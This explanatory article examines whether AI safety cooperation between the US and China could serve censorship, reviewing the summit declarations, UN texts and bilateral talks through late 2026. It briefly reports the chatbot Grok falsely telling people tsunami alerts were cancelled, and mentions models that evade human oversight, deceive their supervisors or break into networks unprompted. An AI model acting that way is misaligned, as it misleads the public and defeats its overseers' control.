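# AI safety cooperation between rival states and the control of information

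## What is the worry about safety and censorship?

In AI safety cooperation between rival states, governments that distrust each other try to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence together. The best-known example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a joint statement on AI risk that both the United States and China signed. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to set up a line of communication on AI incidents. Governments have named disinformation as a risk in some of these joint texts, but they treat false or unwelcome speech very differently at home. Critics therefore worry that a shared promise to make AI safe can also serve as support for censorship.

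### One false flood video

In the summer of 2026 a 53-year-old man in Chongqing, in south-west China, used an AI tool to make a video of a huge flood in the town of Xipeng, including an invented scene in which he jumped into the water to rescue people. He posted it on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and local police punished him. On 23 July the Ministry of Public Security put the case on a list of twenty flood "rumours", seven of which involved AI (CCTV News, 2026, *打击编造传播涉汛等网络谣言 公安部公布20起典型案例*).

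Any government has reason to care about fakes like this, because they do damage. During the same floods, false videos of power cuts set off panic buying of emergency supplies, according to Outlook India's *How AI Deepfakes Are Complicating Disaster Response in China*. A year earlier, when tsunami alerts went out around the Pacific, AI-made clips of giant waves drew millions of views and the chatbot Grok wrongly told people that the authorities had cancelled the alerts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (2025).

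Chinese and EU officials would handle the Xipeng video differently. Beijing treats such a case as a matter of public order. The police rely on a provision, quoted by Xinhua (2026) in *公安机关持续严厉打击编造传播涉汛等涉灾网络谣言，公布15起典型案例*, that sets a penalty of five to ten days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan, for deliberately spreading rumours or falsely reporting a disaster. Serious cases fall under the criminal code and carry up to seven years in prison. A regulator in Brussels would more likely start with the platform and the AI tool. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes, but it mostly lets member states decide whether a false claim is itself illegal.

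An official in Washington would have few legal means to act against the man, because the First Amendment protects much false speech. Officials usually respond with a public answer instead. Michigan Public (2024) reported during that year's hurricanes that the disaster agency FEMA has tried for decades to correct rumours as part of its response.

### What the words mean

Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive people, while misinformation is spread without that intent. The Xipeng video was disinformation, because its maker knew there had been no such flood. The Kerrville Daily Times, a local newspaper, spread misinformation after the Texas floods of July 2025 when it reported that two girls had survived in a tree. It published a correction after learning that the story was untrue. EBU Spotlight's *TikTok disaster accounts use Texas flood fakes to boost engagement* covers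 both the newspaper's error and misleading footage that TikTok accounts posted to win viewers.

Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. It does not show whether the content is true. False posts about the flood that struck the border between Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026 illustrate the difference. In *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, Nicholas used SynthID, an invisible watermark, to trace several dramatic images to AI generators. Other false posts used real film of a 2021 mudslide in Atami, Japan, played backwards, and of a 2025 disaster in the Indian village of Dharali. One post carried genuine footage of the landslide with a caption blaming an American research station. A perfect record of origin would have exposed the AI images and the recycled clips, but it would not have shown that the caption was false.

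Censorship is an authority's suppression of expression because of the ideas or facts it conveys. Read strictly, this definition includes the removal of falsehoods, which is one reason people argue over the word. The clearer cases involve content that is true or that nobody outside the authority can check.

On the Chinese side of the same flood, a blogger's article and raw video of the water destroying the border gate at Gyirong vanished from Chinese social media within hours, and WeChat blocked the clip even in private messages, according to *How China buried Tibet flood images after Nepal disaster* (Zheng, 2026). Censors also deleted a hashtag pointing out that the port had reopened only six months earlier, after a previous flood. The WeChat claim rests on one monitoring group, China Digital Times, which is also the source for a similar account by Lingua Sinica. Some of this is disputed.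 Users posted screenshots to show that footage the BBC described as scrubbed had appeared in Chinese media, as UTS noted in *Barring access and promoting positive news* (2026). The removal was therefore probably patchy and aimed at particular scenes and questions. Official media meanwhile used AI-generated pictures to illustrate the likely origins of the mudslide, according to Human Rights Watch in *Tibet Flood Victims Have a Right to Be Heard* (2026).

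*编造西藏吉隆泥石流虚假灾情信息，多人被处罚* (Zhang, 2026) lists ten punishments that police also published over that flood. None of the entries mentions AI. Nearly all concern a death or missing toll that differed from the official one. One person had written that more than a thousand people were obviously swept away while officials reported three dead and 265 missing. Another, among several wilder posts, repeated a figure of ten thousand dead and added that he did not know whether it was true. By the definitions above, that remark is misinformation at most, but the police treated it as a rumour like the rest.

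### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Roughly, safety in English concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, illustrates the difference between the languages with the British AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name suggests a change of mission in English, but both names use the same word in Chinese. Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, is worried about engineers and wants them to use another term, *anbao*, for security. The ambiguity is a larger problem in politics, because *anquan* is also the word in "national security".

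Negotiators might well write that "the two sides will work together on AI safety." An American official may understand this as a promise about models that could help build a weapon or escape human control. A Chinese official can sign an accurate Chinese version in good faith and understand it as covering those risks and also as a promise to keep AI output from upsetting social order.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on *anquan* whose English version used the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read it as a sign of surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) interprets it in light of a national standard for chatbots that ten of the signatories helped to write. The first group of risks in that standard is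 violations of "core socialist values". The two readings are compatible. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argues that *anquan* in Chinese policy has begun to include existential risks as well, so the word can cover both concerns.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) offers some statistical evidence for the drift in meaning. It measured which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025, on a scale where 1 means that two words always occur together. The closest neighbour was "health" (0.52) in EU texts, "robustness" (0.38) in American texts and "stability" (0.24) in Chinese texts. But "testing" and "rights and interests" both scored 0.23 in the Chinese texts, which therefore support an engineering reading almost as well as a political one. The American texts included an executive order that President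 Trump has since revoked.

### Three things a rule can aim at

Much of the confusion about "safety" clears up once one asks what a given rule targets. A rule can target capability risk, which is danger from what a system is able to do, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. This kind of rule might require tests before release. A rule can also target where content came from, for example by requiring a watermark on every AI-made video, whatever the video shows. Or it can target what content says, which is content control.

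A capability rule would not have applied to the Xipeng video, since making a fake flood video takes no dangerous ability. An origin rule would have put a label on it and left it online. Only a content rule would have taken it down, and the same rule would have covered a text post by someone who had never used an AI tool. The police list includes such a post, by a woman in Guangdong who claimed that bodies filled a sports ground and that the news did not dare report it.

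The line between safety and censorship is not perfectly clear. A developer who stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen is restricting what the model says, but the reason is what a reader could do with the explanation. Specialists in a rival country can check that danger without sharing the developer's politics, but they have no such way to check whether a text is "undermining national unity".

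### The worry, step by step

Put as an argument, the worry has five steps. Evidence can test most of them, though some much more easily than others.

1. Governments that distrust each other need a subject on which both can sign. This is a claim about how negotiators behave, and agendas and successive drafts can bear it out or refute it.
2. Both sides say they dislike disinformation, so it makes a cheap subject. Public texts can settle this, and the answer can change with the government. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of an arrested woman that someone had altered to show her crying, and an official met the criticism by promising that the "memes will continue", as Fortune (2026) reported. That White House does not look like an eager partner for a text against doctored images.
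3. Each government decides alone what counts as false. This is a factual claim, and for China the Gyirong punishments are good evidence. So is the reply of the Chinese embassy in Nepal to people who said that Beijing had failed to warn them of the flood: it called the accusation "fake news", Zheng reports.
4. A joint text then lends legitimacy to suppression at home. This is the step that carries the most weight and the hardest to test. One would look for officials who cite the text to defend a punishment, or for a measure that would not exist without it. The timing tells against the strong version. China made it a crime to spread false disaster reports online in 2015, eight years before Bletchley.
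5. Cooperation may also hand over tools, such as test methods or programs that detect a given kind of content. Evidence here would be a named tool that passed from a joint project to a censor. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended serve any purpose, including censorship. But the Chinese practices they describe, such as filtering training data by keyword, need no agreement between governments. Developers can learn the methods from published research.

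The conclusion that all this would be bad is a value judgement. Someone who believes the police are right to punish people for guessing at death tolls can accept every other step of the argument and see no problem.

### The case for cooperating anyway

States can share an interest without sharing values. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, gave the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow both backed while on bad terms. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes him and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who defended inviting China by saying that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. On this view, dangerous models can come from either of two rival countries, and a government that refuses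 to discuss them learns less about what the other has seen.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, defended a narrower form of cooperation in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026. He concedes to critics that an agreement on terms the two countries define differently "carries little weight", and that they "will never agree" on censorship. He proposes leaving censorship out of the talks and starting with threats both governments fear, such as AI that helps non-state groups build chemical or biological weapons. Although China Media Project is suspicious of the shared vocabulary, it also thinks dialogue about catastrophic risks is right.

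Some doubt that narrow talks stay narrow. Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that American diplomats often complain that China subordinates common problems, such as climate and space debris, to its wider contest with the United States. This is one side's account, but it bears on AI as well. The disagreement with the critics is smaller than the rhetoric suggests. It is about whether negotiators can keep disinformation out of a safety text or, if it goes in, define it narrowly enough that the text cannot be used to justify deleting a hashtag.

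### Three tests

The risk of censorship depends on the particular measure, and first on what it targets. The risk is lowest for measures that target a system's abilities, higher for those that target the origin of content, and highest for those that target what the content says.

Another concern is who decides what is dangerous or false. Outsiders can reproduce a finding that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, but they can't check a police finding that a death toll is wrong in the same way. The published entries on the Gyirong flood contain only the quoted post, the word "rumour" and the penalty. The posts may well have been false, but readers have only the authority's word for it.

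The last test is whether the person affected can contest the decision. Ball and Hackemann use a related criterion for the misuse of AI training methods. They object when a few powerful actors serve themselves at the expense of users who have no "recourse against" those decisions. Chinese law lets a person whom the police have punished ask for a review and then go to court, but formal rights are only part of the answer. In *网警依法查处2起涉吉隆泥石流网络谣言案件*, Legal Daily (2026) reports that a woman in Hunan commented under a news video with her own theory of what caused the Gyirong disaster. She deleted the comment, accepted "criticism and education" and signed a pledge to behave lawfully online. In the United States, a FEMA official who thought her theory wrong could have published a correction, and she could have gone on arguing.

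## What did the Bletchley Declaration and its successors say about disinformation?

If rival governments share a wish to suppress disinformation, the texts they sign together should reflect it. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is a few pages long and uses the word "disinformation" once.

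### Two mentions of false content

The declaration is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories first list concerns such as bias and privacy about ordinary AI systems already used in housing, education and justice. At the end of that list, they "note" possible unforeseen risks from "the capability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content".

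The word "disinformation" appears in the Bletchley Declaration's passage on frontier AI. The signatories say they are especially concerned about misuse and loss of control in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where frontier systems "may amplify risks such as disinformation".

The sentence treats disinformation as an existing problem that a model could make worse. On that reading, it concerns what AI adds, such as the ability of one person to run a thousand fake accounts, and is closer to capability risk than to content control. But the signatories did not define disinformation or settle who identifies it. "Deceptive content" is an even looser term. It would cover a cloned voice used in bank fraud, and a government intolerant of criticism could stretch it to cover a satirical video of its president.

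Later in the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories encourage AI developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, partly to prevent "the amplification of other risks." They ask for nothing more that bears on disinformation, but it is the only amplified risk that the declaration names, so a company could reasonably take this as a request to explain what it does about AI-made falsehoods.

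The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights three times. The signatories welcome past efforts to protect them, recognise that their protection needs attention, and hope that AI will help people enjoy them. The text does not mention freedom of expression, the press or censorship, although the phrase "human rights and fundamental freedoms" in its opening paragraph covers free expression in ordinary UN usage. An explicit mention of free expression would have given critics of Chinese policy a sentence to quote, though perhaps not much leverage, since China's own constitution promises freedom of speech.

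### "National circumstances and applicable legal frameworks"

The phrase "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" appears twice in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories first say that a sensible approach to regulation could include classifying risks on this basis. In the agenda, they promise to collaborate while recognising that their approaches may differ on the same grounds.

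The declaration leaves each state's position unchanged, so Chinese police can still treat the death tolls that people posted after the Gyirong flood as a risk to public order, and American officials can still treat such posts as protected speech.

The phrase suited nearly every government, not only China's. Diplomats had long used similar wording in climate agreements, where rich and poor countries could not accept the same duties. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. The United States had no comparable statute and did not want a text implying it needed one. The governments negotiated in private, so outsiders cannot tell which of them asked for the phrase.

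The phrase did put the democracies that accepted it at a disadvantage. A British diplomat who objects to the Gyirong punishments cannot usefully cite the Bletchley Declaration, because Beijing can reply that the signatories agreed to differ on such matters. But Beijing gains less than it might seem, because its police needed no foreign permission to punish people.

### What the signatories agreed to do

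The signatories' agenda is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", build a common body of evidence about them, and develop their own risk-based policies. These policies include more openness from companies, ways to evaluate models, tools for safety testing, and public research. The signatories also resolve to support an international research network, keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

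None of this obliges a state to remove content, punish a speaker, label a video or act on another government's request. The words "of shared concern" narrow the agenda further by excluding risks that worry only China or only the United States.

The UK government, which hosted the summit, had tried to keep disinformation off the agenda. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limits the focus to misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and to loss of control over advanced systems. It groups misinformation with bias and mass automation as wider harms that other international bodies and national processes could handle best.

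One of eight roundtables on the opening day dealt with AI's effects on society, including election disruption. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes known frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy and human rights, and recommends applying existing rules and evaluating models better. The summary does not use the word "disinformation". The one chair from a Chinese institution, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led a different roundtable, on unpredictable leaps in what models can do. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers later told Parliament that attendees had held substantive discussions on harms from disinformation and had disagreed about which risks should come first.

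Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, complained that the summit's agenda had pushed aside near-term problems such as misinformation and election interference. They suspected that this was for diplomatic reasons, since vague long-term risks may unite 27 countries more easily than "fractious, seemingly intractable challenges". The worry set out earlier depends on disinformation being an easy subject for rivals to agree on. Hall and Ray thought it was a hard one, and the British scope note suggests that the hosts did too.

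The scientific work that began at Bletchley did continue to cover false content. The summit commissioned a report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the state of AI safety research, and every participating country promised to nominate experts. The resulting series sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), malicious use includes harm to individuals through fake content and the manipulation of public opinion. The report does not oblige governments to do anything, but drafters who wanted to put content back on a joint agenda at a future summit could cite it more easily than the Bletchley Declaration's single word on disinformation.

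### The dispute over inviting China

The public argument in Britain was about whether China should attend the summit at all. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, announced the invitation in September 2023, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded a leading AI nation, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. A written answer in UK Parliament's *China* (2023) repeated this argument in October and added that the risks of frontier AI are international by nature. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, argued in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the world would not be safe if China used one method of ensuring AI safety and everyone else used another.

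Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him on 26 October asking him to withdraw China's invitation. In the letter, quoted at length in City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, she wrote that Beijing sees AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that its record on international law made any promise worthless. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) cautiously took the other side. It acknowledged that the invitation might seem to contradict Britain's warnings about China, but noted that official strategy had left room for predictable relations and that China already had detailed AI rules with effects beyond its borders.

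Truss's point about broken promises hardly applied to the text that emerged six days later, because the signatories had promised so little. Her point about state control is more serious, but it concerned repression through technology, and the quoted passages don't mention false content. Other critics had the same fear. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that Bob Seeley, a Conservative MP who usually favoured a harder line on China, welcomed the invitation but warned that rulers could use AI to detect dissent before it happens. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's work on surveillance ran somewhat counter to the values in the international agreements it signs.

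The UK government compromised by including China in the discussions but not in the practical work. Forrest and Devlin reported before the summit that Chinese officials would attend only the opening day. According to Hall and Ray, the Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, also joined closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. But that day's agreement on testing new models, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China. The listed governments planned to share test results and develop common methods. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called them "like-minded".

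This bears on the fear that cooperation hands tools to censors. The part of Bletchley that could have passed tools along left China out.

Disinformation was not a priority for China at the summit either. Henshall reports that Wu defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop the technology, which Bill Drexel took as an allusion to American limits on chip exports. Two weeks earlier, Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposes such barriers. Its text does condemn the use of AI to spread disinformation, alongside interference in other countries' internal affairs and social order. That pairing makes a false story from abroad an offence against sovereignty, an idea that does not appear in the Bletchley text.

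### From Seoul to New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. It produced a leaders' declaration with an annex and a longer statement by ministers, all reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of these documents mentions disinformation. The ministers described two severe risks with some precision: a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight. The word "deception" appears, but it refers to a system that deceives the people supervising it.

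The ministers' statement at Seoul came closer than any other summit text to addressing capability risk alone. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' sessions, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024), but The Independent reported that China did not sign the statement. Concern about free speech commitments is an unlikely reason, since the statement mentioned human rights and fundamental freedoms only in general terms, much as the Bletchley Declaration had. The leaders' declaration went further, with a promise to "protect and promote democratic values", but China did not take part in the leaders' session. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts invited it only to the ministerial meeting.

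At the Paris summit in February 2025, the positions reversed. Business Standard (2025) reported that China and dozens of other countries signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. In the text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted in full, the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The text also refers to human rights law, but does not single out freedom of expression.

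"Information integrity" is an ambiguous term. A press-freedom group can take it to mean public access to reliable reporting, including reporting that embarrasses a government, while a censor can take it to mean an internet free of rumours. The problem resembles the one with *anquan*, except that here the ambiguity is in English.

Neither the American nor the British explanation for refusing depended on the information-integrity sentence. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship, but most of his speech attacked heavy regulation. The British government attributed its refusal to a lack of practical clarity on global governance and too little attention to national security.

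A year later, almost everybody signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. By 24 February 2026, 91 countries and global organisations had joined (IANS, 2026), including the United States, China, Britain and Russia (ThePrint, 2026). The full text, reproduced in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), contains nothing on false content, human rights or free expression. The signatories promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and they describe many of the initiatives as voluntary.

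Even the word "safety" is gone. The relevant chapter is called "Secure and Trusted AI" and favours industry-led voluntary measures. The change in wording would not be visible in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### The United Nations texts

The UN General Assembly gave false content more attention. In March 2024 it adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In it, governments warned that misuse of AI could damage information integrity and access to information. To counter this, they encouraged media literacy and tools such as watermarks and labels, which are origin measures in the terms used earlier because they help people see where content came from. They also affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline.

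China led a second resolution, which the United States co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024. China chose to focus it on development, through training, infrastructure and technical help so that poorer countries can use AI. The resolution contains no commitments on false content.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote in September 2024, as an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. The leaders promise to strengthen cooperation against misinformation and disinformation, a commitment that is stronger than anything on the subject from the AI summits and wider because it includes misinformation. But in the same passage they promise to protect privacy and freedom of expression, and elsewhere to refrain from internet shutdowns. Most of their remedies give people more information, through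 school curricula, support for independent media, and pressure on technology companies to label AI-made material.

Despite that wording, Chinese police punished people over the Gyirong flood about two years later. Critics can cite the Compact but have no court in which to enforce it.

None of the texts in the table is legally binding. Governments that want binding rules on online crime have negotiated a separate UN cybercrime convention, and the United States and China tend to take their disputes to bilateral talks.

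| Text | False content | Rights and speech | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI may "amplify" disinformation; "deceptive content" | Human rights in general | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Risk to information integrity; encourages labels and watermarks | Same rights online as offline | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Nothing | Democratic values, human rights, fundamental freedoms | Not invited | Signed |
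| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Nothing | Human rights and fundamental freedoms | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | No commitment | Human rights in general | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Cooperation against misinformation and disinformation | Freedom of expression by name | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Information integrity" | Human rights law | Signed | Refused |
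| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Is there a shared wish to suppress disinformation?

The signatories were willing to call disinformation a problem, but there is little evidence that they shared a wish to suppress it. No government committed in any of these texts to take content down. Where they proposed remedies, they chose labels, literacy and transparency from companies, all of which leave false posts online.

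Disinformation went from one weak sentence at Bletchley to no mention at New Delhi, whose declaration has the longest list of signatories in the summit series. If the subject were what brings rivals together, one would expect it to have grown as drafters looked for common ground. By the New Delhi summit, the American government was hostile to official campaigns against false speech, and it joined China in signing only a text that avoided the subject. The rivals' agreement at Bletchley seems to have rested on the risks of misuse and loss of control, with disinformation as one of several additions that no one objected to strongly enough to remove.

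A better complaint is that, apart from the Compact, none of the summit texts mentions freedom of expression. A government that wants to defend deleting content in the language of AI safety can quote Bletchley on disinformation without having to explain away a mention of free expression in the same text. It would be quoting a single word out of context, and no signatory would be bound to agree. Later summits have not closed this gap, and by New Delhi the drafters had dropped the references to both disinformation and human rights.

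## Is disinformation on the agenda when Washington and Beijing talk about AI?

No published text from the US–China talks on AI mentions disinformation. The two governments have officially reported discussing AI at five main meetings since May 2024, and their statements cover nuclear weapons, human control, model testing and incidents. They publish only short summaries, known as readouts, so outsiders cannot rule out that someone raised disinformation. If anyone did, it was probably as a complaint about the other side.

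### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, with support from several other agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) among them. The CAC oversees online content in China, so a censor took part in a meeting on AI safety. But the CAC also regulates generative AI services, and it would have attended any talks about chatbots.

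The American and Chinese readouts from Geneva barely overlap. The White House said its officials stressed safe and trustworthy systems and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The Americans did not publicly specify what they meant by "misuse", which could cover covert propaganda but could equally cover surveillance or cyberattacks.

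Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing treated the meeting partly as a pillar of the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

Biden and Xi reached the first specific agreement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts, the presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise, but making it doesn't require them to agree on what is true or who may say it.

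The official AI dialogue lapsed after Geneva. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another round. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### The dialogue returns in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, saying in general terms that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that month that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and that they could begin within four to eight weeks.

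In July the two sides had still not settled who would attend the talks, where they would meet or what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026). China was still working out which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks. Disinformation is therefore an unlikely subject, since no technical test can determine whether a post is a rumour.

The first exchange seems to have happened in September, alongside trade consultations between the two economic teams in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the exchange but does not describe its content. When the visit ended, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a line of communication for AI incidents.

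ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are closely worded with two small differences. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026".

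*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government, however, kept writing "AI". The mismatch probably does no harm, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. But it shows that the two governments could announce a deal with little agreement on terms, and wording would matter far more in a text on disinformation.

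During the visit, Xi came closest to raising disinformation when he told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The scientific report series that began at Bletchley classes fake content as malicious use, so a Chinese official could later argue that the phrase covers such content. American officials have used similar language to refer to terrorists and criminals. Kimmel, the former diplomat who favours narrow talks, cites Xi's use of the phrase at a Shanghai AI conference in July as an example of this ambiguity.

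### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks. It might carry a warning about a fake video, depending on what the governments count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

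Bessent has described a channel for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. As he describes it, the channel concerns capability risk. If a model from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese network without instructions, for example, an American official might use the channel so that Beijing did not mistake the intrusion for an attack. The channel would be poorly suited to a forged video of a naval collision, because the two governments might not know whose model had made it, or whether the maker had used AI at all.

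The Chinese wording, "AI-related incidents", is looser. It could cover a forged video, and perhaps a wave of posts that Beijing regards as foreign interference. If Chinese officials used the channel to ask Washington to act against such posts, this would turn safety cooperation into a request for censorship. There is no public evidence that they have done so or plan to. Negotiators could rule out such requests with one sentence defining an incident by what an AI system did, regardless of what people said about it.

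The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They would more likely use military channels to deal with a fake that threatened to start a fight, though a call might go unanswered. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a dedicated telephone link and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

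### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual Asia-Pacific summit. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and to keep it under human control. He mentioned cooperation against online fraud in a separate passage, alongside drugs and illegal migration. Both countries punish this kind of deception and already handle it as police work, outside the AI talks.

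The American accounts came from interviews. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI, which Euronews contrasted with Xi's position in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

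Bessent gave the most detail. He told CNBC after the trip that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he also said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The narrower rule would not cover the thousands of minor decisions that armed forces make every day. The Chinese readout doesn't mention military AI and has only the general sentence about human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

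It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as set for November (Abiri, 2026).

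The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have taken the place of a working session. Before the summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side mentioned such an exchange in its account of the summit.

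| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI; misuse, including by China | UN-led governance; protest at American restrictions | Not named |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | The same | Not named |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Develop AI and improve its governance | Not named |
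| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel; "malicious use" | Not named |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails"; humans in military decisions | Safety risks; human control | Not named |

### What experts think the two governments could manage

Kimmel surveyed people who had taken part in such talks. Seven were former American officials who joined dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Six worked in Track II talks on AI safety, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counts twelve series of such talks between China and the West. Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make real progress, and once for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

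The groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable but disagreed about what was possible. The former officials scored only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four topics ranked highest, none of them about false content: models that help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

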